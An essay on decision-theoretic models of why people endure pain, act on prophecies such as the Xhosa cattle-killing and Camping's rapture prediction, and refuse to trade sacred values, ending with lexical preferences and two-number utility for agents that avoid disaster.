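Here u(x) is the ordinary utility of doing x, including any pain. A person's type is a fact about her that she cares about and cannot discover by introspection, but that her actions may reveal. The function v(type) is the pleasure or distress she would feel on learning that she is that type, and E[v(type) | x] is its average value given what she would believe about herself after doing x. The weight λ measures how much she cares about such news. The last part of the formula is her diagnostic utility, the satisfaction she gets from what an act reveals rather than from what it causes.

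Bovens's *A Response to Prelec* gives the example of a Calvinist considering a single sin. The sin has positive ordinary utility, because it is pleasant and cannot change God's decision about his salvation, but negative diagnostic utility, because it suggests that he is not saved. Similarly, one cigarette does little harm to the lungs of someone who has given up smoking, but it suggests that she is the sort of person who relapses. Her case is less purely diagnostic than the Calvinist's, because losing confidence in herself could make her smoke more.

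Suppose Carla has her arm in cold water. Half of all people are hardy and half are tender, and Carla is tender but does not know it. Another minute causes a tender person 10 units of pain and a hardy person none, so hardy people always hold on. Knowing for certain that she was hardy would be worth 100 to Carla, and knowing that she was tender would be worth 0. Her λ is 0.3.

If she takes her own behaviour at face value, she thinks that no tender person would bear 10 units of pain for nothing, so anyone who holds on must be hardy. Then

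U(hold on) = −10 + 0.3 × 100 = 20 and U(let go) = 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.

She holds on and concludes, wrongly, that she is hardy. The pain is worth bearing for anybody with a λ above 0.1.

### People who see through themselves

Carla may know herself better than this. She may realise that a tender person who wanted good news would hold on too. If everybody holds on, then holding on proves nothing, and she should still think that she has an even chance of being hardy. Her diagnostic utility from holding on is therefore 0.3 × 50 = 15. Letting go would still prove that she is tender, because no hardy person does it. So

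U(hold on) = −10 + 15 = 5 and U(let go) = 0.

She bears the pain even though she knows she will learn nothing from it. Knowing this raises the λ she needs from 0.1 to 0.2, but she still has a motive, which is now to avoid bad news. If λ is between 0.1 and 0.2, some tender people hold on and others let go.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate this with a doctoral student who has made no progress for years and keeps announcing that she will finish her dissertation on time. The announcement may not convince anyone, including her. But if she said she would not finish, everyone would believe it, so she has to keep saying she will.

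Carla would have been better off without the test, since she would have had the same even chance of being hardy and been spared the pain. A person who understands her own motives might therefore avoid such tests, much as some responders in the ultimatum game chose not to learn whether an offer was unfair.

The model fits the cold-water experiment reasonably well. The 29 students who denied changing their times resemble the Carla who takes her behaviour at face value, and the nine who admitted it resemble the Carla who doesn't. It is harder to explain why only two of those nine expected to have good hearts. If they discounted their own performance, they should have returned to whatever they believed before the test, and more of them should have expected good hearts unless they were already pessimistic. With so few people, this may be chance.

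Carla's choice depends on how much the water hurts her, so some part of her must respond to her being tender, yet she does not know that she is tender. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec accept this and divide a person into one mechanism that selects actions and another that draws conclusions from them. The philosopher Alfred Mele disagrees. In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), he argues against treating self-deception like the deception of one person by another. On his account, a student's wish for a healthy heart leads her both to hold on for longer and to believe that she isn't trying to, without any intention to deceive herself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever makes her try must register both her natural tolerance and the faked one, which a mere bias could not do.

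Bodner and Prelec's reply assumes that a student who kept her arm in the water longer had to try. But pain can feel less bad when it seems to be good news, so a student who thinks that tolerance is a healthy sign may find the water easier to bear. If so, her belief has changed u(x), and the 29 students who said they had not changed their times on purpose were telling the truth. To test this, researchers could ask students to rate the pain every few seconds. If students with opposite beliefs about tolerance gave the same ratings but took their arms out at different times, Bodner and Prelec's explanation would be more plausible.

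### Wanting to be brave and wanting to believe it

A defender of causal decision theory can say that Carla's choice does have an effect, because it changes what she believes about herself. On this view, she bears the pain as a means to a pleasant belief. She should then be just as happy to get the belief painlessly from a hypnotist, like the one who offered to convince the library donor that her library would stand.

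Many climbers would presumably turn the hypnotist down because they want to be brave, and falsely believing they were brave would be no use to them. Bodner and Prelec's formula, like a utility function over the donor's experiences, cannot represent this preference, because its diagnostic part depends only on what a person believes.

Climbers also differ from the students in the experiment because courage is not fixed in the way a heart condition is. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things. A climber who keeps going through a storm may be training herself to keep going, and if she always turns back, she may become unable to do anything else. Her act then partly causes the character it reveals. A modeller who treated her courage as a fixed type would count the act only as evidence of her courage and miss its effect on it.

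### Acts that stand for something

Some people endure pain that neither tells them anything about themselves nor changes them. A widow might climb a steep hill on bad knees on each anniversary of her husband's death, because they used to climb it together. She is sure that she loved him and would be just as sure if she stayed at home one year, so the diagnostic part of Bodner and Prelec's formula is the same whether she climbs or not. Since climbing also causes her 10 units of pain, the formula implies that she should stay at home.

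Robert Nozick had a name for what is missing. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he argued that an act can stand for something a person values, and that some of the value of the thing then passes to the act. He called this symbolic utility. He suggested that the value of an act is a weighted sum of its expected utility on the causal reading, its expected utility on the evidential reading, and its symbolic utility:

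DV(A) = W₁ × CEU(A) + W₂ × EEU(A) + W₃ × SU(A).

If climbing the hill has a weighted symbolic utility of 15 for the widow, she will accept 10 units of pain to climb it. The same act can have both symbolic and evidential value. A man who has just stopped smoking may refuse a cigarette because accepting it would be evidence that he will relapse, or because one cigarette stands, in his mind, for all the others. If he knew that he would never relapse, the evidence would no longer matter, but the cigarette might still stand for his old life.

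Nozick's account is closer to the widow's reasons than Bodner and Prelec's, but it predicts much less. Their formula ties diagnostic utility to probabilities, so it implies that a person will endure less pain for a signal she has seen through and none for news she already has. Nozick gave no comparable rule for determining what an act stands for or how much value passes to it. If the widow took a taxi to the top this year, a modeller could say afterwards that the view now symbolised her marriage, and if she refused the taxi, that the pain did. To predict her choice, the modeller would have to ask her beforehand what the climb means to her.

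### Pain in front of other people

Perhaps people mostly endure pain to impress others. Xygalatas describes the Thaipusam Kavadi festival in Mauritius, where Hindu devotees of the god Muruga pierce their bodies with needles, hooks and skewers, carry heavy objects for hours in the sun, and drag large chariots by chains fixed to their skin. A half-hearted believer probably wouldn't go through with this, so a devotee's neighbours have some reason to trust his commitment.

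The mathematics hardly changes if the devotee cares about his neighbours' beliefs instead of his own:

U(x) = u(x) + μ × E[w(type) | x],

where the neighbours now draw the conclusion from x, w is what their opinion of his type is worth to him, and μ is how much he cares. The trap that caught Carla can catch him as well. If every young man in the village takes the hooks, taking them proves very little about anybody, but refusing them could ruin him.

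*Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (Xygalatas, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2013) compared this festival with a gentler ritual. The researchers offered each participant ten 20-rupee coins for completing a survey, roughly two days' wages for an unskilled worker according to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*. They then asked for an anonymous donation to charity. People who had performed the painful ritual gave about twice as much as those who had performed the gentler one, and those who reported more pain gave more. Relatives and friends who had only watched the painful ritual were just as generous. Joseph Bulbulia, one of the researchers, says in *Pain makes people more charitable* (2013) that the size of a gift depended on how much pain a person associated with the ritual, not on whether they had taken part.

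Pain can signal commitment only if the two go together, and the donations suggest that they do. This doesn't show that pain made the devotees generous, because nobody assigned them to their rituals at random, and the most devout may have chosen both the most hooks and the largest gifts. People who only watched were generous too, which suggests that strong shared feelings also played a part, since watching is too easy to prove anything about the watcher. Xygalatas and colleagues measured only how devotees and spectators treated a charity. The signalling account also requires that neighbours treat devotees better afterwards, and that devotees take the hooks to earn that treatment.

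The ritual may also benefit the devotee himself. Xygalatas later returned to Mauritius with health-monitoring equipment, and he reports in Sapiens' *How Rituals of Pain Help Heal* that those who suffered the most benefited the most. If a devotee expects to feel better, the ritual is closer to an unpleasant medicine than to a signal. But he may take part for other reasons and benefit without expecting to.

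One could look for devotees who would put the hooks in at home and tell nobody, as some climbers go up alone and never mention it. These devotees could not be trying to impress their neighbours, but they may believe that Muruga can see them and want him to know how much they are willing to bear. The Calvinist cannot have this motive, because she believes God has already decided whether she will be saved.

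## People who act on a prophecy

Calvinists believe that God has decided their fate without telling them what it is. Other people act because somebody has told them what will happen, and a few have given up nearly everything they owned as a result.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a Xhosa girl of about fifteen in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, said she had met two men at a river who gave the names of people long dead. In the account that Peires (1987) reproduces in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, they told her that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the living slaughtered all their cattle. The men said the cattle had to be killed because people who practised witchcraft had reared them with defiled hands. The Xhosa also had to stop cultivating, give up witchcraft, and prepare new houses, corn pits and cattle-folds.

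Between April 1856 and May 1857, about 85 per cent of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn. Peires estimates that they slaughtered 400,000 cattle and that 40,000 people starved to death. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. The Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years, but they then lost almost all their remaining land to white settlers and to black clients of the Cape government.

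Historians still disagree about why they did it. Sir George Grey, the governor of the Cape, accused the Xhosa chiefs of plotting to start a war, while many Xhosa have since accused Grey of plotting to trick their ancestors. Peires rejects both theories. He also thinks it is misleading to call the movement traditional, as Monica Wilson and John Zarwan did. The Xhosa had long sacrificed cattle, but they had never destroyed their own means of subsistence or expected the dead to return at any moment.

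Peires begins his own explanation with lungsickness, a cattle disease that reached the Cape in 1853 on a ship carrying Friesian bulls. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Infected animals could look healthy for months and then bring down a whole herd, so fencing and quarantine did little good. He considers the disease a necessary but not sufficient cause, since it spread all over Africa without the same result. In Xhosaland it struck people whom the colonists had repeatedly defeated and driven off their land, and who had heard rumours that Russia was beating the British in the Crimea.

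Peires believes that the movement appealed to the overwhelming majority of Xhosa, whatever their interests. Timothy Stapleton argued in 1991 that it was closer to a revolt by commoners against chiefs who had failed them. In a 1989 book, Peires also identified Mhlakaza, the uncle who spoke for Nongqawuse, as Wilhelm Goliat, a former servant of the Anglican archdeacon of Grahamstown, which would help explain how Christian ideas entered the prophecy. Davies (2007) calls this identification a "delusion" in the subtitle of *Raising the dead*, and LitNet's *In search of Nongqawuse by Treive Nicholas* cites the death notice of a man called Goliath against Peires's claim that Mhlakaza died in the famine. The idea of a resurrection need not have come from Goliat, since a prophet called Nxele had promised in 1818–19 that the dead would come out alive from beneath a rock.

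### Believing the forecast

A person may act on a prophecy simply because he believes it. Expected utility theory can represent his choice with ordinary motives and unusual probabilities.

A man with 100 cattle might think there is a probability p that he will receive 200 new ones if he kills his own. If his herd is healthy and he expects to keep 95 of them, he should kill them only if 200p is more than 95, so p must be above 0.475. If he expects to lose cattle at the rate Phatho did and have only 4 left, he should kill them if p is above 0.02. Lungsickness left a man with much less to lose, so he could obey the prophecy while thinking it was almost certainly false.

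The Xhosa king, Sarhili, seems to have started in this way. At first he kept his corn, and a colonial official believed he was killing cattle only in herds that already had the disease. Later behaviour is better evidence of conviction. The dead did not rise on 16 August 1856, the first date the prophets set, and Sarhili announced that this was because people had sold cattle instead of sacrificing them. From then on, believers turned down good prices for live animals, which a doubter with a dying herd would have accepted. They sacrificed the animals and sold the hides for very little.

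A man who gave the prophecy no chance of coming true might still have killed his cattle because he was afraid of his neighbours. Chief Mhala believed that a man who killed his cattle proved he did not use witchcraft or had given it up, so a man who kept his herd invited suspicion. Some evidence suggests that the Xhosa had executed several people as witches when lungsickness first spread. A young man in Mauritius might similarly take the hooks because refusing would disgrace him.

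### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

To see why, suppose each depositor gets 10 if everyone leaves their money in the bank. If she alone withdraws, she gets 8, because she loses interest. If everyone else withdraws, the bank has to sell what it owns cheaply, and she gets 5 if she joins them and nothing if she waits. Let q be the probability she assigns to a run. Then

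U(wait) = 10(1 − q) and U(withdraw) = 8(1 − q) + 5q.

She withdraws if q is more than 2/7, or about 0.29. So there is a run if everybody expects one, and everybody waits if they expect calm. Utilities alone do not settle which will happen, as with the responder whose friends might expect her to refuse an insulting offer. A modeller has to find an equilibrium, a set of expectations and choices that confirm one another, and also explain why people settled on that equilibrium and not the other. A prophet can be the reason, by giving everybody the same expectation at the same time.

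The expectation that everyone would obey Nongqawuse's prophecy may have been self-fulfilling, although the prophecy itself was not, since killing cattle could not make the dead rise. If every other household in a village is killing its cattle, a man who spares his herd looks like a witch, so he has a reason to kill it too. He doesn't have that reason when few households are killing their cattle, because sparing a herd is then not a sign of witchcraft.

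### Playing a part in what was foretold

The man who bears pain because a prophecy says he will bear it need not expect any reward for it, and nobody else has to act for it to come true. He may think of the prophecy as giving him a part to play. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed a way to represent such motives in *Economics and Identity* (2000). They add a person's identity, I, to the things that determine his utility:

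U = U(a, b, I),

where a stands for his own actions and b for other people's. I depends on which social category he belongs to, how well he fits it, and how people in that category are supposed to behave. In a simple version, he loses an amount k whenever he does something his role forbids. If the pain costs him 10 and k is 15, staying is worth −10 and leaving is worth −15, so he stays. He is not looking for a sign of his fate, as the Calvinist is, because he already knows which part is his.

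In Akerlof and Kranton's model, one person's behaviour can also threaten another's identity, and the second person may accept a loss to punish the first. This fits a village where sincere believers make trouble for a man who keeps his cattle. The prospect of punishment would give even a man with no sense of duty a reason to obey.

The model works only once somebody has established what the role requires. If the prophecy says that a man will suffer, for example, they need to know whether he may take a painkiller and whether he must seek out pain if it does not come. As with the widow's climb, an observer would have to ask him beforehand, though here other people who know the prophecy could also answer.

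### A believer and a doubter who always choose alike

Two men might kill their cattle on the same day for different reasons. The believer puts the probability that the dead will rise at 0.8, and wants the new cattle they will bring. The doubter puts it at only 0.1, but if his ancestors do return, it will matter enormously to him that he helped bring them back.

| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
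| Probability that the dead rise | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Value of having obeyed, if they do | 10 | 80 |
| Probability × value | 8 | 8 |
| Probability that they do not rise | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Value of having kept his herd, if they do not | 9 | 2 |
| Probability × value | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If a man who kills his herd gets nothing when the dead stay dead, and a man who keeps it gets nothing when they rise, killing is worth 8 and keeping is worth 1.8 to both men. The agreement extends to every other choice they could face. Take any act that leads to x if the dead rise and to y if they do not, and let u and v be the believer's utilities in the two cases. The doubter's utilities are 8 times u and 2/9 of v, and

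0.8 × u(x) + 0.2 × v(y) = 0.1 × 8u(x) + 0.9 × (2/9)v(y).

The two sides are equal for any x and y, so the men rank all acts in the same order, including selling half the herd or betting a cow on the outcome. An observer can infer only the products of probability and value from their choices, and could fit the same choices with a probability of 0.5 by changing the values again.

New evidence about the prophecy does not distinguish them either, if they agree on how strong it is. If both consider an omen half as likely when the prophecy is true as when it is false, seeing it reduces the 8 to 4, relative to the 1.8, for both.

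An official deciding how much grain to store for the hungry would need only the products, but a missionary trying to save the herds would also need to know why each man was killing his cattle. Suppose the missionary persuaded both men that the ancestors would forgive anyone who kept his cattle, and the doubter's 80 fell to 10. Killing would then be worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the doubter, less than 1.8, so he would keep his herd. The believer would carry on killing because he was thinking of the new cattle.

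### Aumann's letter to Savage

The doubter has state-dependent utility, meaning that how much he values something depends on which state of the world is true. This causes trouble for the standard method of inferring beliefs from choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles come with known probabilities, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts. If someone prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it stays dry, Savage's method implies that he thinks rain is more likely.

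The economist Robert Aumann challenged this in a letter that Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In his example, a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines several ways the husband, Mr Smith, might react to her death.

In one version, he thinks she has an even chance, but money would be worth only half as much to him without her. He therefore values $50 if she lives the same as $100 if she dies. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die, which is a two-thirds chance of survival. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so they don't reveal the observer's error. In a bleaker version, he would care about nothing if she died. He would then give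 up any sum payable if she died for a penny payable if she lived, and the observer would conclude that he was certain she would live.

Savage replied by re-describing the outcomes, so that "$50 and she is alive" differs from "$50 and she is dead", just as an insulting $2 differs from an innocent one. This is awkward here because Savage's theory requires a person to rank acts that attach any outcome to any state. Mr Smith would have to consider an act that gives him "$50 and she is alive" even if the operation kills her. The Xhosa would have to consider one that leads to "my herd is gone and my father has risen" on a morning when nobody has risen. Nobody can offer a person such an act, though he can perhaps imagine it.

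Edi Karni and David Schmeidler got round this by asking for preferences about hypothetical situations with given probabilities. An interviewer could ask each Xhosa man what he would do if the prophecy had a 0.3 chance of being true. For the believer, killing his herd would be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and keeping it 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so he would keep it. For the doubter, killing would be worth 24 and keeping 1.4, so he would still kill. Once the answers reveal each man's values, the observer can divide the products of probability and value by those values to recover his actual probabilities. Baccelli points out that these answers are not choices, since nobody can choose to hold a different belief. He argues that any complete solution to Aumann's problem must use preferences that go beyond choices. This is a serious limitation for economists who want to rely on revealed preference alone.

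### Asking people and offering them bets

The simplest remedy is to ask people how likely they think the prophecy is. But professing belief may be part of the role, in which case a doubter would say 0.8 too. If he had to bet at those odds, he would expect to lose money. A bet can therefore reveal his doubt if his sense of duty affects only what he does with his cattle and a coin is worth the same to him whether or not the dead rise. It fails if his utility for money also depends on whether the prophecy comes true, as Mr Smith's depends on the outcome of the operation.

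In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) studied a group whose utility for money would depend on a prophecy. The American radio preacher Harold Camping had predicted that the rapture, when Christ would take believers up to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011, and that the world would end five months later (Religioscope, *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs*, 2013). The researchers offered members of a group that shared this expectation prizes of varying amounts, payable before or after 21 May. Someone who expected to be taken up to heaven that day would have no use for money paid afterwards.

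A member who cares only about money and chooses $5 before the prophesied date over $500 after it must think there is less than a 1 per cent chance that she will still be on earth to collect the $500. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) quotes Augenblick and colleagues' conclusion that members' beliefs were extreme, sincere and unresponsive to changes in price.

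A sense of duty could produce the same refusal, because accepting money for the week after the rapture might feel like a betrayal. If the member privately thought the world had a 0.9 chance of carrying on, the later prize would be worth $450 to her, and she would turn it down only if avoiding the betrayal were worth more than $445 to her. That is a lot of money to give up for consistency, so sincere belief seems the better explanation. The case for sincere belief would be stronger still if nobody in the group could find out what she chose.

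### When the date passes

What people do after a prophecy fails might also show what moved them. Someone who acted only on a forecast should be surprised and then stop, while someone who felt bound to a role might carry on if the role did not depend on the forecast coming true. The cattle-killing is a poor test because the prophecy was conditional. As long as some people had sold or kept their cattle, a believer could reasonably say that the Xhosa had not yet met the condition, and go on killing after August 1856 because he still believed the forecast.

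*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small Chicago group around Dorothy Martin. She said that beings from space had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before the flood. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

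No saucers came, and early that morning Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with something else one knows. People who had given up too much to abandon the prophecy could ease the discomfort by persuading others, since a belief feels more plausible when more people share it.

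Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes nearly all of this, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time. The group had been seeking converts for months. A magazine had printed letters about the prophecy from Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two main followers. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The researchers also influenced the group. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone.

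Kelly also claims that belief in the prophecy soon died, but his evidence for this is weaker. The group broke up, and Martin's later writings never mention the flood. But Kelly's main evidence that she recanted is a 1955 interview in which she said she had not really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. In the same article, Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks could be retreats, but they could also be attempts to save the prophecy by reinterpreting it, as Festinger's theory would predict. SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, quotes a news report according to which not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older view.

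Studies of other groups support Kelly on recruitment. A Pentecostal group did not start seeking converts when the apocalypse it had predicted did not come, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions. It is less clear whether such groups usually survive. Two influential reviews concluded that many do, but Kelly objects that surviving groups are much easier for researchers to find than those that have dissolved.

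Kelly's archive also contains a speech that Laughead made on the night itself. After his walkout, Riecken had told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead, who had just lost his university job for promoting the prophecy, answered that he had burned every bridge and could not let himself doubt. "I know who I am and I know what I've got to do," he said. He may have been trying to comfort a friend, but if he meant it, he fits neither column of the table. Expected utility theory treats the probability of an outcome and its value as separate. Laughead seems to have believed the prophecy partly because he had already given up so much to play his part in it, so his role helped determine how probable he thought it was. He might have honestly told an observer that the probability of the flood was 0.8, and the observer could still have misunderstood why he was waiting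 for the saucers.

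## People who refuse to sell what they hold sacred

Xhosa believers turned down good prices for live cattle because they expected the dead to bring them better cattle. Other people refuse to sell even though they expect nothing in return for refusing. An Israeli settler may say that no benefit could justify giving up part of the Land of Israel, and a Palestinian refugee may say the same about the right to return to the home his family lost in 1948. If they mean what they say, no offer would be enough for either of them. They object to the sale itself, unlike a founder who won't sell her company to a particular rival because he laughed at her.

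### Offering money for land

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond when somebody raises the offer. They put experiments into surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. Some also held an issue sacred, meaning they rejected any trade over it for peace, however much their people would benefit. These absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

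Each participant judged one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal. In the basic version of one of the experiments with settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank but would not take in any refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession would have changed little in practice, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out. The researchers measured participants' anger and disgust, and how much they expected their own side to support violence against the deal. They also asked refugees how much joy they would feel on hearing of a suicide attack.

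Adding a material benefit made ordinary opponents less hostile to a deal and absolutists more hostile. Absolutists reacted badly even when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash. Symbolic concessions from the other side made them less hostile. The odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust roughly halved, as did the odds that an absolutist refugee would feel joy at an attack. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by about three quarters. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so absolutists were probably not just taking them as evidence that the other side would keep its word.

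Because the deal was imaginary, people could easily exaggerate their outrage in the hope of better terms. Ordinary opponents had the same reason to exaggerate as those who held the issue sacred, but they became calmer when the offer improved. *What Sustains Wars* warns that paying would-be extremists to give up their cause could backfire, though it acknowledges that groups competing for power and resources may also do a lot of calculating.

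### Taboo trade-offs

Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive as well as difficult. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues distinguish a taboo trade-off, which sets a sacred value against money, from a tragic one, which sets one sacred value against another. They had 228 people read about a hospital director's decision. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver.

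Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he decided after long thought. Long thought raised average outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale in the taboo version, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 in the tragic version. Even when Robert saved Johnny, people were angrier with him if he had hesitated over the money. Johnny gets his liver either way, so a model of people's reactions would have to count Robert's thoughts as part of the outcome.

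People disagree about which trades are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but the libertarians (only twelve people) were barely annoyed. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. People might have accepted Robert's decision to spend the $1 million on equipment if he had said it would save other children.

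### Selling a statement in a laboratory

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) studied whether people weigh costs and benefits when they think about sacred values. They recruited 43 adults and scanned the brains of 32. Participants read 62 pairs of opposing statements and chose the one in each pair that was true of them. Some pairs concerned Coke and Pepsi, and others concerned God or killing an innocent person. Afterwards, participants could sell their answers by naming a price between $1 and $100 and rolling dice. If the roll was higher than the price, they earned the amount rolled and had to sign a document containing the opposite statement. If they refused to name a price for an answer, Berns and colleagues classified it as sacred.

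Participants were scanned earlier, while they read the statements and before they knew they would be able to sell anything. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Previous studies had linked the first region to moral judgement and the second to retrieving rules. Statements they were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal regions that were more active when people chose by costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues concluded that people retrieve sacred values as rules and do not calculate their utility.

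Brain regions have several functions, so activity in one of them does not reliably show what somebody is thinking. Refusing to sell also cost participants little money, because each received the average over all 62 statements and selling one more could add at most about $1.60, although the instructions told people to value each statement on the full scale. A later study, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, scanned supporters of an Al Qaeda associate and found less activity in several frontal and parietal regions for sacred values than for others. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* interprets such results as a sign that people deliberate less about costs and benefits, but cautions that the researchers had selected people with extreme views.

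Even if Berns and colleagues are right about how people think, a utility function might still fit people's refusals to sell, depending on how they rank the options.

### Lexical priority

The usual formal model of a sacred value is lexical priority, an ordering in which no amount of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one. Dictionaries order words this way, putting every word that begins with *a* before every word that begins with *b*, whatever letters follow.

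Suppose a settler called Miriam cares first about keeping the land and then about money for her town. She would rather keep the land and get nothing than lose it for any sum, even $1 billion. If two deals leave her with the same land, she takes the one that pays the town more.

Miriam's preferences violate the continuity axiom. Her best outcome is to keep the land and receive $1 billion, her second best is just to keep the land, and her worst is to lose it and get nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But for Miriam, any gamble that risks losing the land is worse than just keeping it, however small the risk. If the risk is zero, she is certain to get both the land and the $1 billion, which is better than just keeping the land. So no gamble is exactly as good as the middle outcome.

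If she never had to gamble, and could only keep all the land or lose all of it, a single number would still be enough to rank her options:

u = s + m/(1 + m),

where s is 1 if she keeps the land and 0 if she loses it, and m is the money in billions of dollars. Keeping the land is always worth at least 1, and losing it is always worth less than 1. The trouble starts when someone uses these numbers to predict her gambles. Keeping the land with $1 billion is worth 1.5, so a two-thirds chance of that and a one-third chance of losing everything is worth 1, the same as keeping the land for certain. Miriam would not dream of taking a one-third chance of losing the land.

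In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu gave an example of a lexical ordering that no real-valued function can represent, even without gambles. In a version for Miriam, s is any share of the land from 0 to 1. She prefers a larger share, however small the difference, and between equal shares she prefers the one that comes with $1. If a utility function u represented these preferences, u(s, $1) would be greater than u(s, $0) for every s, and the gap between the two numbers would contain a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers). The gaps for different shares cannot overlap. For example, the gap for 0.6 lies above the gap for 0.5, because she prefers a share of 0.6 with no money to a share of 0.5 with $1. Every share would therefore need its own fraction. But all the fractions can be put in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor had proved that no such list can contain every number between 0 and 1,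 so there are too few fractions for u to exist.

In the same year, Melvin Hausner showed that an ordered list of numbers can instead represent a person's preferences if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. The modeller calculates the expected value of each number separately and compares options by their first number, using the next only to break a tie. Keeping the land for certain with no money gives Miriam (1, 0). A 99 per cent chance of both the land and $1 billion, and otherwise nothing, gives her (0.99, 0.99). She prefers (1, 0) because 1 is greater than 0.99, regardless of the money.

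### When an agent needs two numbers

Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list has to be. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, found a simple condition under which an agent needs exactly two numbers. Suppose there is a disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble, meaning one with no chance of the disaster. Suppose also that the agent's preferences among safe gambles satisfy all four axioms, and that it prefers some safe gambles to others. Then each safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the disaster has the utility (−1, 0).

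The first number for any plan is therefore minus the probability of disaster. The second is the probability of safety multiplied by the expected utility if all goes well. For example, an agent might have three plans. The first has a 0.1 chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 50, which gives (−0.1, 45). The second has the same risk but is otherwise worth 10, which gives (−0.1, 9). The third is safe and worth 1, which gives (0, 1). The agent chooses the safe plan. If that plan were unavailable, it would choose the one worth 50.

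For an agent that collects rewards step by step, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events do not affect how it ranks possible futures. Each step's reward is then multiplied by the chance that the agent stays safe afterwards. If the agent earns 5 and then follows the plan worth (−0.1, 45), where −0.1 represents a 10% chance of becoming unsafe, the total with no discount for delay is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 45) = (−0.1, 49.5).

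In the model, as with ordinary rewards, one fixed way of acting is best from every starting point, given a standard condition on how much later rewards count. There may be no such way of acting if a designer instead limits the probability of disaster and maximises reward within that limit. But the model treats everything that happens after a disaster as equally bad. Miriam would still prefer a town with money to one without it if she had already lost the land, so representing her preferences requires Hausner's more general scheme. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that must never be traded off against anything else could be uncommon in practice.

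### How absolute the refusals are

If Miriam gave the land strict lexical priority, money could affect her choice only between options that carried exactly the same risk to the land. Real options almost never do, so money would hardly ever affect what she chose.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people gave up some of their absolute refusals when questioned but kept most of them. They asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. In 57 per cent of their answers, the students said that no benefit could make the act acceptable. When asked to think of a benefit that would, they could do so for about half of their refusals but changed only about 10 per cent of their refusals. In a later experiment, absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent for the issues on which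 people had to look for exceptions, and hardly changed for the others.

People also chose between things they had called absolute. When they had to decide which of two protected government programmes to cut, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species, they usually did not consider it immoral to cut either one to save the other. This is compatible with lexical priority, because both sacred goods could count towards the first number.

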